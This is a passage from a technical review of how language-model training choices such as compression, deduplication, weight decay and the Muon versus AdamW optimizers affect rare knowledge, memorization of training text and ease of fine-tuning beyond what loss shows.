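At 30 percent pruning, the number of classes flagged was barely above the 50 or so that chance alone would produce at the threshold used. At 50 percent, overall accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, but the losses were concentrated in a few classes. Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantization harms classes less unevenly than heavy pruning does. But at equal accuracy, 8-bit quantization affected more classes than light pruning did.

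They also looked for images on which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from the original networks'. These images were already hard for the original networks, which got only about 40 percent of them right. Human reviewers found that 20 percent had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9 percent of other images, so some of the apparent damage is disagreement over images without a good label.

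Language models sometimes lose rare knowledge first. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, cut the numbers passed between a model's layers to 4 bits. With the best settings, perplexity rose by 6 to 16 percent, while accuracy on trivia and similar questions fell by 10 to 23 percent. A model was six to eight times as likely to lose a fact that none of the three other models knew as one that all three knew. Perplexity still ranked the more harmful setting as worse in 33 of 34 pairs. A developer could therefore use it to choose between two methods of this kind, but not to judge how much harm the chosen one does.

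Loss comparisons across different models are less reliable. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) tested whether 27 quantized models could define 429 rare words and use them in sentences. At about 2.6 bits per weight, perplexity rose by similar amounts in two of the models, 44.7 and 47.6 percent, but the first lost 3.6 percent of its correct definitions and the second lost 43.6 percent. One quantized model no longer identified "dirge" as an English word but still used it in a sentence, "We decided to take a dirge through Europe".

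Most models above about 3 billion parameters did well, and 4-bit versions of all the models with at least a billion were fine. Compression also doesn't always harm rare knowledge most. Singh and colleagues cite a study by Wu and colleagues in which compressed models of 8 to 9 billion parameters lost more of their accuracy on popular people and things than on obscure ones. Language can matter as much as rarity. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) reports that 3-bit quantization raised perplexity most in languages with non-Latin scripts, and only a little more in French and Spanish than in English.

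### Reporting loss by slice

Averaging the loss over a slice, such as recall tokens or text in Korean, takes almost no extra computation, because the computer already has the loss for every token. Slices would have revealed the weak recall of RWKV and Kimi Delta Attention immediately. They would also reveal the effect of a filter if the developer tests on text the filter would have removed.

A slice of the test text needs enough tokens to compare two models' losses precisely. If the difference in loss has a standard deviation of about 1 nat across tokens, the standard error of the average difference is 0.01 nats with 10,000 independent tokens, but 0.2 nats with 25. To test very rare abilities, a developer would have to collect or write text for that purpose.

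Someone also has to think of which slice of tokens to measure. The recall tokens in *Zoology* cover exact repetitions, so they miss cases where a text first mentions "the physician" and later "the doctor". The loss on a slice is still an average, so it can hide variation within the slice. The four linear models in the 2026 comparison were 0.12 to 0.22 nats worse on recall tokens overall, which reveals little about how much worse they were at long distances.

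Loss on a slice may not match what users experience. Lindqvist and Orvieto changed the answers in documents supplied with trivia questions and checked whether models gave the new answer. With ordinary questions, standard attention did so 16.4 percent of the time and Kimi Delta Attention 14.4 percent. When the prompt ended with the four words that came just before the answer in the document, the rates rose to 73.8 and 60.3 percent. The change in phrasing widened the gap between them from 2 percentage points to 13.5.

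Some abilities can't be tied to a particular set of tokens. In multi-hop reasoning, for example, each word may be easy to predict when the words before it are correct, but loss on existing text doesn't measure how the model continues after it makes a mistake.

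## Memorization of training text

A model has memorized a passage if training on that passage made the model better at predicting it. Some memorization is useful, since a model has to store facts and famous quotations. It is harmful when the model reproduces a private phone number or a copyrighted chapter, or does well on a test because its training data included the questions. Held-out loss doesn't measure memorization directly, and some training changes that lower this loss also make a model memorize more.

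### How researchers measure memorization

Verbatim extraction tests whether a model will write out its training text. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorization for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed give a model the first 12 to 20 tokens of a training passage and have it continue by always choosing the most probable next token. They count the passage as memorized if the output contains the next 20 tokens exactly. A match shows text that a user could obtain from the model, though common phrases can match by coincidence. Failing to match is only weak evidence that the passage wasn't memorized, because another prompt might succeed and a near-perfect copy fails if a single word is wrong.

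Membership inference means guessing whether a model trained on a particular document, usually from how low its loss is. Researchers often score the guesses by AUC, the probability that a training document ranks above one the model never saw, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing. But a document can also have a low loss because its text is easy to predict. Many tests also compared older documents with newer ones, which differ in other ways besides membership. On several of these tests, simple programs that did not use the model at all beat the best published methods.

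Counterfactual memorization removes the effect of difficulty by comparing two models that differ only in whether they trained on the document:

memorization = loss without the document − loss with it

Comparing a model trained on a document with one trained without it isolates the document's effect, but takes two training runs. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, had to do only one of them because they used OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data in order. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents similar in source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair. They then repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the model's training with the chosen documents inserted, and used the institute's own model as the version without them.

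In 4,832 of the pairs, both documents were new to the model and the chosen one was added to the training data once. This lowered its loss by 0.022 nats per token relative to its partner, making each token about 2 percent more probable. The effect was in the expected direction in 85 percent of pairs. Yet guessing membership from the new model's loss alone gave an AUC of only 0.519. Even a comparison with the institute's model, which a real attacker would not have, identified only 3.8 percent of inserted documents at a 1 percent false positive rate. Testing thirteen matched pairs together, however, was enough to detect training on a collection about 80 percent of the time. A failed membership test on one document is therefore poor evidence that training on it had no effect.

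### Why a lower loss is ambiguous

A model's loss on held-out text can fall because the model has learned general patterns, or because it has memorized training text that also appears in the held-out set. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports that 4.6 percent of the validation documents in C4, a widely used web corpus, had near-copies in the training data, as did 14.4 percent of those in RealNews, a news corpus. One 61-word sentence about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times in C4's training data and 61 times in its validation set.

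Suppose one change to a training recipe lowers the loss by 0.01 nats on every validation document. Another lowers it by 0.3 nats on the 4.6 percent of documents that have near-copies in the training data, and doesn't affect the rest. If the documents are equally long, the second change lowers the average loss by 0.014 nats, so a developer choosing by loss would pick it, even though it only improved the model's recall of memorized text. Near-copies can be common enough to affect results. The published model Transformer-XL had a perplexity of 21.8 on its official held-out text but 23.6 on the part without near-copies, a difference of 0.08 nats. Any model would benefit from near-copies, and the benefit would be larger for models that memorize more.

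Comparing two models' losses can also overstate memorization. The model that Banaei and colleagues trained had a loss 0.042 nats lower than the institute's on scientific papers from the arXiv website that neither model had seen, most likely because the text inserted into its training data was mainly other arXiv papers. Training on a particular paper lowered the loss on it by only another 0.023 nats. Memorization therefore accounted for just over a third of the difference between the two models on an inserted paper.

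### Deduplication

Lee and colleagues removed repeated text from C4 in two ways. One method sorts every possible ending of the corpus alphabetically, so that repeated passages land next to each other, and deletes repeats of at least 50 tokens. In "banana", for instance, the endings "ana" and "anana" are neighbours, which reveals that "ana" occurs twice. The other method finds near-copies, such as advertisements that differ only in the name of a city, by comparing the five-token sequences in two documents:

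overlap = sequences in both documents / sequences in either

If two documents each have 100 distinct sequences and share 90 of them, their overlap is 90/110, or 0.82. Comparing every pair of documents in the corpus would take too long, so a fast approximation first picks likely matches. With the researchers' settings, it picks over 99 percent of pairs with an overlap of 0.8 but only about 2 percent of those with an overlap of 0.6.

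A separate model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on each version of C4, and each model generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. The table gives the share of generated tokens that were part of a run of 50 or more tokens copied exactly from the training data.

| Training data | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-copies removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
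| Exact repeats removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Deduplicating training data made models copy from it roughly ten times less often. It also shrank datasets by up to 19 percent, so training took fewer steps to reach the same or better accuracy. The change improved both privacy and efficiency because training repeatedly on the same text, such as an advertisement, wastes computation and teaches the model to reproduce it.

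A developer who looked only at loss could have adopted or rejected deduplication, depending on the validation text. Deduplicated models did significantly worse than the original models on C4 validation documents with copies in the training data, and about as well on the others. On Wikipedia text, removing exact repeats lowered the perplexity of the 1.5-billion-parameter model by almost 3 points. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), models with 146 million parameters had a higher loss on the ordinary C4 validation set when their training data was deduplicated. A developer who relied on that result would have kept the duplicates, although part of their apparent benefit probably came from overlap between the training and validation data.

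Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues also recommended deduplication in 2022, after finding that models regenerate repeated passages more often. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) argues that developers should deduplicate the data for any model they deploy, even if neither loss nor test scores improve. Danny Hernandez and colleagues found in the same year that performance can fall significantly when repeated text exceeds about 3 percent of the data, so choosing changes by loss gives some protection against heavy repetition.

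Deduplication doesn't fully prevent memorization. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirms that it reduces memorization but suggests that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes will miss some copies. Deduplication also doesn't remove a password that appears only once. It may have side effects too. Lee and colleagues point out that lines crediting an author often recur across documents, so a model trained after repeats are removed could learn the content without the credit.

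### Corpus size and model size

Memorization depends on both how many times a passage appears in the training text and how much other text the model is trained on. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 and 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, biographies, chats and test questions at random, with each item appearing 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The insertions made up less than 0.1 percent of the training text. They also trained matching models without the insertions as controls.

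For the same number of copies, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less on nearly every task than those trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on a passage's frequency relative to the size of the corpus. If only that ratio mattered, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would have the same effect as 80 in 500 billion, but the experiment tested only two corpus sizes, which is too few to establish that exact relationship.

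For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, using loss to guess whether a passage from a little-known book was in the training data had an AUC of 0.54 for passages included once, 0.73 for those included 16 times and 0.996 for those included 64 times. With the smaller corpus, 16 copies of a biography were enough for a well-informed attacker to recover missing personal details almost every time. Memorizing test questions didn't give the models the underlying skill. On one reasoning test, they did worse on slightly altered versions of questions they had seen than on new questions.

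Larger models memorize text after seeing fewer copies of it, as Kushal Tirumala and colleagues reported in 2022. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* by inserting benchmark questions four times into 7 billion tokens of training text. A model with 124 million parameters scored 5 percentage points higher on those questions than on similar ones it hadn't seen, and a model with 1.6 billion scored 20 points higher. A developer who enlarges a model to lower its loss therefore also increases memorization, unless the corpus grows enough to compensate.

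### Forgetting

Models also forget what they have memorized. Bordt and colleagues measured training length in multiples of the Chinchilla amount, a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. They inserted questions up to 144 times between the first and second multiples, then continued training on fresh text. After five more multiples, the model's advantage on those questions had disappeared. When they instead kept repeating the same 100 million tokens, forgetting stopped before it was complete, so it depends on fresh text as well as further training.

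Bordt and colleagues also worked out how quickly weight decay shrinks what a single AdamW update added to the weights. With learning rate η and decay setting λ, the share left after T steps is:

share left = (1 − ηλ)^T

With a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 0.1, about 37 percent of an update remains after 10,000 steps and 1 percent after 46,000. With weight decay of 0.01, the update takes ten times as long to shrink to each of these levels. In the experiments, models forgot even faster than this formula predicts, and some forgetting happened without any weight decay, but stronger decay sped it up. A developer who reduces weight decay to lower the loss would therefore probably also make the model remember individual passages for longer, besides affecting how well it learns from later training.

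A faster recipe could have a similar effect. If a new optimizer reaches the target loss on half as many tokens and the developer stops there, the model trains on less new text after its early examples and so has less chance to forget them.

A higher learning rate makes a model memorize new documents more strongly but also forget earlier ones faster. Banaei and colleagues lowered the rate steadily to zero over about 24,000 updates and checked the model after every 1,000. Training on documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates, when the rate was high, initially reduced the loss on those documents by 0.084 nats per token, but only 21 percent of that reduction survived to the end. For documents inserted after update 20,000, the initial reduction was just 0.022, of which 82 percent survived. Both groups therefore ended with a reduction of about 0.018. Developers change learning-rate schedules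 to lower the model's loss, and a different schedule would probably make the final reductions unequal.

Timing mattered much more in *Hubble*, which covered all of pretraining. A model that saw the inserted text only in the first quarter of training had not retained it by the end, while one that saw it only in the last quarter memorized more than one that saw the copies spread throughout. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend putting sensitive text early in training. Developers often save their best data for the final stage, however, because it improves the model most there.

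Later training on instructions and preferences removes little of the effect. When Banaei and colleagues put both their models through OLMo's full set of later stages, 89 percent of the average effect remained. The evidence on forgetting comes mainly from natural documents and benchmark questions, and Bordt and colleagues warn that models may forget random strings, such as passwords, differently.

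### More passes over a small, good dataset

Suppose a developer has 100 million tokens of excellent scientific papers to mix into a final training stage of 50 billion tokens. One pass takes up 0.2 percent of the stage and eight passes take up 1.6 percent. Eight passes give a validation loss 0.004 nats lower than one, so the developer keeps them. The loss figure is invented, but Banaei and colleagues measured what repetition does to memorization by inserting arXiv papers several times:

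| Copies of each paper | Loss reduction caused by the paper itself, nats per token | Papers identified, with 1% false accusations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 79% |

If these rates applied, the change would make memorization of each paper about seven times as strong. Someone with a nearly identical model that hadn't trained on the papers could then identify most of them. The percentages are approximate because they are based on about 100 pairs at each level above one copy. The effect grew in proportion to the number of copies, up to 0.726 nats at 32 copies.

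Most of the papers would still not be extractable. If the loss on an unseen paper is 2.5 nats per token, eight copies lower it to 2.34, and the chance of sampling a particular 50-token passage is still only about e^−117. Passages that are already easy to predict, such as licence notices and standard definitions, need far less repetition before the model reproduces them. An extraction test could therefore find almost nothing even if the model had memorized every paper to some degree.

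Repetition may keep lowering validation loss far beyond the point where individual documents become identifiable. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, small models trained on only 100 million different tokens reached their lowest loss with 59 passes, though that is a more extreme situation than a mixture with plenty of fresh text. The repeated papers would also take the place of fresh text, and training on fresh text helps the model forget other passages.

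### Deciding when to stop fine-tuning

Developers also use loss to choose which saved copy of a fine-tuned model to keep. Slack and Al Moubayed fine-tuned models of 1.4 to 70 billion parameters for up to eight passes over at most 5,000 examples. Memorization rose sharply in the first few passes, often well before validation perplexity reached its lowest point. The copies with the lowest perplexity had memorized substantially more than the copies with the best task scores.

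Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a case where selecting on accuracy is the riskier choice in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on worked mathematics solutions. Between the third and tenth passes through the training data, accuracy on a standard test barely changed, from 75.6 to 76.4 percent, while perplexity on the reference solutions rose more than fourfold. The model from the tenth pass fit its training solutions more closely than the one from the third, but scored about 2 points lower on unfamiliar kinds of mathematics problems. These changes happened sooner with a higher learning rate.

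Task scores peaked early in the first study, and in the second they levelled off and gave no reason to stop training. Neither measure reliably limits memorization, so a developer who wants to limit it has to measure it. Slack and Al Moubayed tried this by stopping training when the model's outputs shared too many four- to six-token sequences with the training examples. For Pythia 12B, an open model, this reduced the share of memorized examples from 21.8 to 9.8 percent, but task performance was about 8 percent below the best achieved.

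### Muon, AdamW and SGD

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare how much language models memorize when trained with Muon and with AdamW to the same loss. There is reason to expect a difference, because Muon's advantage on rare facts could extend to rare private details. Wang and colleagues found that most of this advantage remained when they used Muon only for the feed-forward layers and the matrices that carry information out of attention, and Adam for the matrices that determine where the model attends. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (Li, Di and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a simplified model of fact recall, an idealized Muon keeps reducing error quickly on facts already learned fairly well, while gradient descent slows down. Both studies find that the results for Adam depend on the representation.

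Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) ran the closest experiment on language in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*. They mixed ordinary text with text whose tokens they had shuffled, which a model could learn only by rote. They gave each model 128 tokens of a training passage and checked whether it continued it correctly.

| Optimizer | Final training loss | Ordinary text, next 8 tokens right | Shuffled text, next 8 tokens right |
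|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.143 | 44.8% | 12.2% |
| AdamW | 1.440 | 49.8% | 7.0% |
| SGD | 2.310 | 60.3% | 1.3% |

The model trained with Muon memorized more of the shuffled text than any other, but it also had the lowest training loss, so part of its lead may come from being further along in training. That can't easily explain why it memorized less ordinary text than the AdamW model, since further progress should have increased both. The optimizer therefore seems to affect which text a model memorizes as well as how much. Stopping both runs at the same loss, say 1.44, would be a simple way to check this. Phone numbers and passwords resemble the shuffled text because no general pattern predicts them.

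One comparison of optimizers comes close to matching them on loss, though for small image classifiers. In *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum (2026) tried to reconstruct training images from a network's weights alone. In the simplest case, SGD trains a one-layer classifier on one image with pixel values (3, 1, −2). The weights end up in the same proportions, so anyone with the weights can see the image. An idealized Adam gives weights proportional to (1, 1, −1), which reveal only the signs of the pixel values. With more layers and images, the attacker has to search for a set of images that would account for the final weights.

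Habani and colleagues trained networks with each optimizer to tell vehicles from animals until the training loss fell below 0.00000001. The table gives the average similarity between the 30 best reconstructions and the real images, where 1 is a perfect match and reconstructions scoring above 0.4 are recognizable.

| Training images | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.449 | 0.181 | 0.585 |
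| 100 | 0.623 | 0.149 | 0.698 |
| 500 | 0.234 | 0.137 | 0.613 |
| 1,000 | 0.300 | 0.120 | 0.419 |

Muon leaked the most and Adam the least at every size. In a much narrower network, Muon and SGD were almost equal, and the attack recovered no recognizable images from either. The attack relies on a different mathematical condition for each optimizer, so Adam's low scores show resistance to this attack but don't show that its weights contain less information about the images. The Muon networks used SGD for their first and last layers, where developers of language models normally use AdamW. The attack also needs a network that fits its few training images almost perfectly, and a language model never fits a corpus of billions of tokens that closely.

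## Ease of further training

Developers train nearly every base model further before anyone uses it. Plasticity is how well a pretrained model learns from this further training. Researchers usually measure it by fine-tuning the model on a task and testing it on that task. Forgetting is how much worse the model becomes at what it could do before, usually measured by the rise in its loss on ordinary pretraining text.

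Pretraining loss doesn't measure how a model will respond to further training. It depends only on the predictions the model makes when pretraining ends, and further training changes the weights that produce those predictions. Suppose base model A has a loss of 2.60 and base model B has a loss of 2.62. A developer fine-tunes both until they answer medical questions equally well, which raises A's loss on ordinary text by 0.10, to 2.70, and B's by 0.03, to 2.65. B is now the better model because it matches A on medical questions and has a lower loss on ordinary text, but a developer who compared only the base models would have discarded it.

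### Equal loss, different transfer

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, looked for models with equal loss that differ in how useful they are for new tasks. They trained networks to fill in missing words, partly on text from an artificial grammar, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. They then froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its internal signals to identify hidden parts of a sentence's structure.

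| How the model got its probabilities | Pretraining loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with AdamW | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to spoil transfer | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of the exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the lowest possible loss and the worst accuracy. Its only internal signals are the final probabilities, which give the classifier little information. So although Pinsker's inequality limits how much two models with low excess loss can differ in their predictions, it does not limit how much they can differ in how well they transfer.

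No developer would choose the spoiled model or the lookup table. In a more realistic comparison, the researchers trained a 330-million-parameter model on books, with and without two common safeguards against overfitting: weight decay and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Both versions had a loss of 1.85, but after fine-tuning, the version with the safeguards was 1.3 to 1.4 percentage points more accurate on two language tasks. Larger models also transferred better than smaller ones with almost the same loss, by 2.0 to 6.9 points depending on the training text.

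### Flatness

Liu and colleagues propose that the better models lie in flatter regions, where changing the weights a little hardly raises the loss. Let θ be the weights at the end of pretraining and Δ the change that later training makes to them. The loss on the original text becomes approximately:

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

H, the Hessian, is a table of how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The full formula also has a term for the slope, which is close to zero after long training. Moving a single weight with curvature h by Δ raises the loss by ½ × h × Δ². A move of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 if h is 100, but by only 0.02 if h is 4. A network has weights of both kinds, so forgetting depends on the direction of the change as well as its size.

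The researchers measured flatness by the trace of H, the sum of the curvatures for all the weights. A small trace means a flat region. Among models with losses between 3.204 and 3.208 on the grammar text, the trace closely tracked accuracy on the new task, but the loss did not.

The formula explains why a flat model should forget less, but not why it should have more useful internal signals, since the experiments on those signals left the weights unchanged. Liu and colleagues prove a link between flatness and useful signals only for a simple artificial language, and they note that a network can generalize well without being flat.

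### Weight decay

Many developers set weight decay to 0.1, and those who tune it usually do so by loss. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models that differed only in this setting, then fine-tuned them in the same way. Most of the models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla ratio. One group trained on 140, because developers often train small models for much longer to get a good model that is cheap to run. The table gives the best weight decay for each measure. Reasoning is the average over six sets of worked problems in subjects such as mathematics and medicine.

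| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best for pretraining loss | Best for reasoning after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 type, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 type, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 type, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 type, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 type, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

These optima are rough. Where the two columns differ, their values are only one step apart among those the researchers fine-tuned. At 20 tokens per parameter, a developer who tuned by loss would already choose a value well above 0.1, which would also help plasticity.

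The conflict is clearer at 140 tokens per parameter. The loss was 2.609 with a weight decay of 0.1, 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1.0, but the two models with higher loss did noticeably better at reasoning after fine-tuning. Few developers would keep a change that raised the loss by almost 0.1 nats. A decay of 0.3 looks like a better choice than 1.0, because the model trained with 1.0 scored only 56 percent on tests of language and common sense before fine-tuning, compared with 61 percent for 0.1 and 60 percent for 0.3.

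Han and colleagues repeated the comparison with different learning rates in pretraining, and with different learning rates, batch sizes and weight decay in fine-tuning. Across 270 more fine-tuned models, higher weight decay in pretraining still gave better results. It also helped with a safety task. For this, they fine-tuned models on 20,000 ordinary instructions mixed with 300 to 2,000 safety examples, then had another model score the harmfulness of the answers to 100 malicious requests. The task tests how readily a model learns safe behaviour, but not whether it keeps that behaviour.

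Three measurements may help explain the benefit. With more weight decay, simple classifiers could read a text's topic and sentiment more accurately from the model's internal signals. The matrices that determine where the model attends had fewer independent directions, about half as many at a decay of 1.0. The gap between the loss on training text and on held-out text also shrank. Han and colleagues note that these are only correlations, although a controlled experiment showed the effect of weight decay itself. The more plastic models also sometimes forgot more.

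Han and colleagues confirm earlier research which found that the weight decay that minimizes loss falls as training gets longer. Developers who choose weight decay by loss would therefore reduce it each time they lengthen training, and lose some plasticity each time. This is a directed shift, like the one in the 50-round example with a correlation above zero. But the largest model Han and colleagues tested had 4 billion parameters, and they expect that for very large models with long training, the lower loss may matter more than the plasticity.

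### Catastrophic overtraining

Longer pretraining can make a model harder to fine-tune. In 2025, Jacob Springer and colleagues found that past some point, more pretraining keeps lowering the base model's loss but makes the model worse after fine-tuning, because its weights become more sensitive to change. They call this catastrophic overtraining.

Watts, Li and colleagues, in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, reproduced this result with models of 60 million parameters trained on up to 192 billion tokens, or 3,200 per parameter. They fine-tuned saved copies of each model until the copies reached a fixed level on a new task, then measured the loss on pretraining text again. For models pretrained with AdamW, this loss first fell with longer pretraining, as the base model improved, and later rose. A developer who watched only the base model's loss would have continued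 training past the point where the loss after fine-tuning was lowest.

In 2023 experiments by Liu and colleagues, models kept getting better at new tasks when training continued after the loss had stopped falling, which seems to show the opposite. But the researchers tested the models by training only a classifier on top and leaving the network's weights unchanged, so the network couldn't forget anything. Longer training could improve a model's internal signals and still make its weights more fragile.

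### Muon and AdamW after fine-tuning

Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, tested whether Muon's lower loss persists after fine-tuning. They pretrained nearly 600 models with 30 to 600 million parameters and did about 29,000 fine-tuning runs. When they tuned Muon and AdamW for pretraining loss, Muon reached the lower loss at every model size and amount of data. For models with 60 million parameters trained on 20 to 160 tokens per parameter, Muon's loss was 0.03 to 0.20 nats lower.

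A higher learning rate makes a model learn more of the new task but also forget more, so one fine-tuning run per model would not give a fair comparison. The researchers therefore fine-tuned each base model at many learning rates and recorded its loss on the new task and on pretraining text. The best combinations of these two losses form a curve called the learning–forgetting frontier. The fine-tuning gap is the average distance between the two optimizers' frontiers, counted as positive when AdamW's is better. The table gives the crossover budget, the smallest number of pretraining tokens per parameter at which the gap was positive.

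| Parameters | Instructions (Alpaca) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Music (MusicPile) | Mathematics questions (StackMathQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 160 | 80 | 640 | 320 |
| 60 million | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 100 million | 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 300 million | 40 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| 600 million | 20 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

At 600 million parameters, AdamW had caught up with Muon on all four datasets by the Chinchilla amount of 20 tokens per parameter. On school mathematics, it was already ahead at the smallest budget tested. Li and colleagues attribute the trend to two changes as models grow. Muon's lead in pretraining loss narrows, and the models pretrained with it forget increasingly more than those pretrained with AdamW when both have learned the new task equally well.

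The reversal also appeared when they chose the base models by their frontiers instead of by loss. They then tried two standard remedies for forgetting on the models with 60 million parameters. One mixed 10 to 30 percent pretraining text into the fine-tuning data, and the other penalized changes to important weights. These remedies could delay the crossover, which moved from 80 to 320 tokens per parameter on two of the datasets. AdamW still performed better at large budgets, with one exception.

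The researchers found a similar result when they added random noise to the weights of models trained with AdamW and Muon, at 36 combinations of size and budget. In every case, it took more noise to raise the loss of AdamW's model by a given amount than Muon's, typically 1.4 times as much. This fits the flatness account, although Muon's lower starting loss can outweigh the difference when training is short.

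Ruan and colleagues earlier found that Muon learns more robust features and is also ahead after fine-tuning. Their findings don't contradict the results above because, according to Li and colleagues, Ruan's group tested only small amounts of pretraining data.

### The margin-to-spread ratio

Li and colleagues propose a measure of the fragility that loss misses. Let h be the average amount by which the right token's raw score exceeds the wrong tokens' raw scores, and let κ be the standard deviation of the wrong tokens' scores. The margin-to-spread ratio is:

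ρ = h / κ

Two models can have the same loss and different ratios, as in this invented example with four tokens:

| | Score of the right token | Scores of the wrong tokens | Loss | h | κ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.072 | 4.0 | 0.82 | 4.9 |
| Model B | 5 | 2.3, 0, −2 | 0.072 | 4.9 | 1.76 | 2.8 |

Fine-tuning disturbs these scores. If the disturbance acts like random noise with standard deviation σ on each score, the share of wrong tokens that stay below the right one is on average at least:

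ρ² / (ρ² + 1 + 2σ²/κ²)

With noise as large as each model's spread, this guarantees 89 percent for A and 72 percent for B. With the same noise on both, σ = 1, it guarantees 86 percent for A and 83 percent for B. The ratio is therefore most informative when the disturbance grows with the spread of the scores.

To explain the reversal, the researchers analysed a simple memory that stores N facts in a square matrix with d rows. They treat the number of facts per row, γ = N/d, as the data budget. After one training step from zero, with many facts per row, the optimizers' ratios compare as follows:

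ρ for gradient descent / ρ for Muon ≈ (3π/8) × (1 − 0.9/γ)

This is about 0.97 with five facts per row and 1.07 with ten. For weights of a given overall size, the average margin grows with the overlap between the weights and the gradient, so gradient descent gets the largest margin possible. Muon evens out the strengths of the directions, which leaves its margin about 15 percent below that maximum when γ is large. Gradient descent's wrong scores are spread roughly √(1 + 2/γ) times as widely. This outweighs its larger margin when there are few facts, but the difference in spread shrinks as the number of facts grows.

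The proof covers gradient descent, but developers use AdamW. The ratio for a simplified AdamW step also rose relative to Muon's as γ increased, but it was still only 0.93 times Muon's at 64 facts per row. In the trained language models, Muon had the larger ratio at small budgets and AdamW had the larger ratio at large ones. Across 72 of these models, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the amount of noise a model could tolerate. The evidence that the ratio is a sign of fragility is stronger than the proof's explanation of why AdamW overtakes Muon.

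### Using the same optimizer in both stages

A developer who pretrains with one optimizer can fine-tune with another. *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, the study that includes the shuffled-text experiment on memorization, examines this choice. Liu and colleagues pretrained small GPT-2 models with AdamW or Muon, then fine-tuned them on instructions, mathematics and code. Fine-tuning with the optimizer used in pretraining always gave the better frontier. The same was true on mathematics for Llama-2 7B, a much larger model that Meta pretrained with AdamW.

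Their explanation starts from how much a change ΔW to a layer's weights alters the layer's output for old inputs x:

forgetting ≈ ½ × average of |ΔW x|²

Models pretrained with AdamW have sparser internal signals, with more of the strength in a few numbers. An AdamW step changes most weights by a similar amount. If it adds 0.1 to each of four weights, the output changes by 0.1 for the sparse input (1, 0, 0, 0) and by 0.2 for (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has the same length. AdamW's updates therefore disturb a model pretrained with AdamW less than they would disturb one with evenly spread signals. Liu and colleagues prove that using the same optimizer for pretraining and further training is close to the best choice, but only under strong assumptions about these signals.

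They also compared using Muon throughout with AdamW throughout. Muon's base model was only 0.036 nats better on web text but 0.31 nats better on mathematics. After fine-tuning, Muon was clearly ahead on instructions, slightly ahead on code and slightly behind on mathematics. They suspect that with so little data, a model trained with Muon memorizes examples before learning the pattern.

Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, found that switching optimizers between stages did little harm. They pretrained models with 1.2 billion parameters, choosing Muon or AdamW at random for each step, and tested seven different probabilities for that choice. They varied the mixture again during fine-tuning on a broad collection of instructions. The table shows average scores on six benchmarks for the combinations that used only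 one optimizer in each stage, including results for a second set of models pretrained on about eight times as much data.

| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | 20 tokens per parameter | 160 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | AdamW | 15.8 | 22.0 |
| AdamW | Muon | 17.2 | 21.9 |
| Muon | AdamW | 17.0 | 24.7 |
| Muon | Muon | 18.8 | 27.6 |

To separate the effect of matching from the merits of each optimizer, Zhao and colleagues calculate an interaction:

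interaction = score − pretraining optimizer's average − fine-tuning optimizer's average + overall average

For AdamW in both stages at 20 tokens per parameter, the interaction calculated from the four scores in the table is 15.8 − 16.5 − 16.4 + 17.2 = 0.1 points, which is negligible. Across all 49 mixtures, the interactions were also small and followed no consistent pattern.

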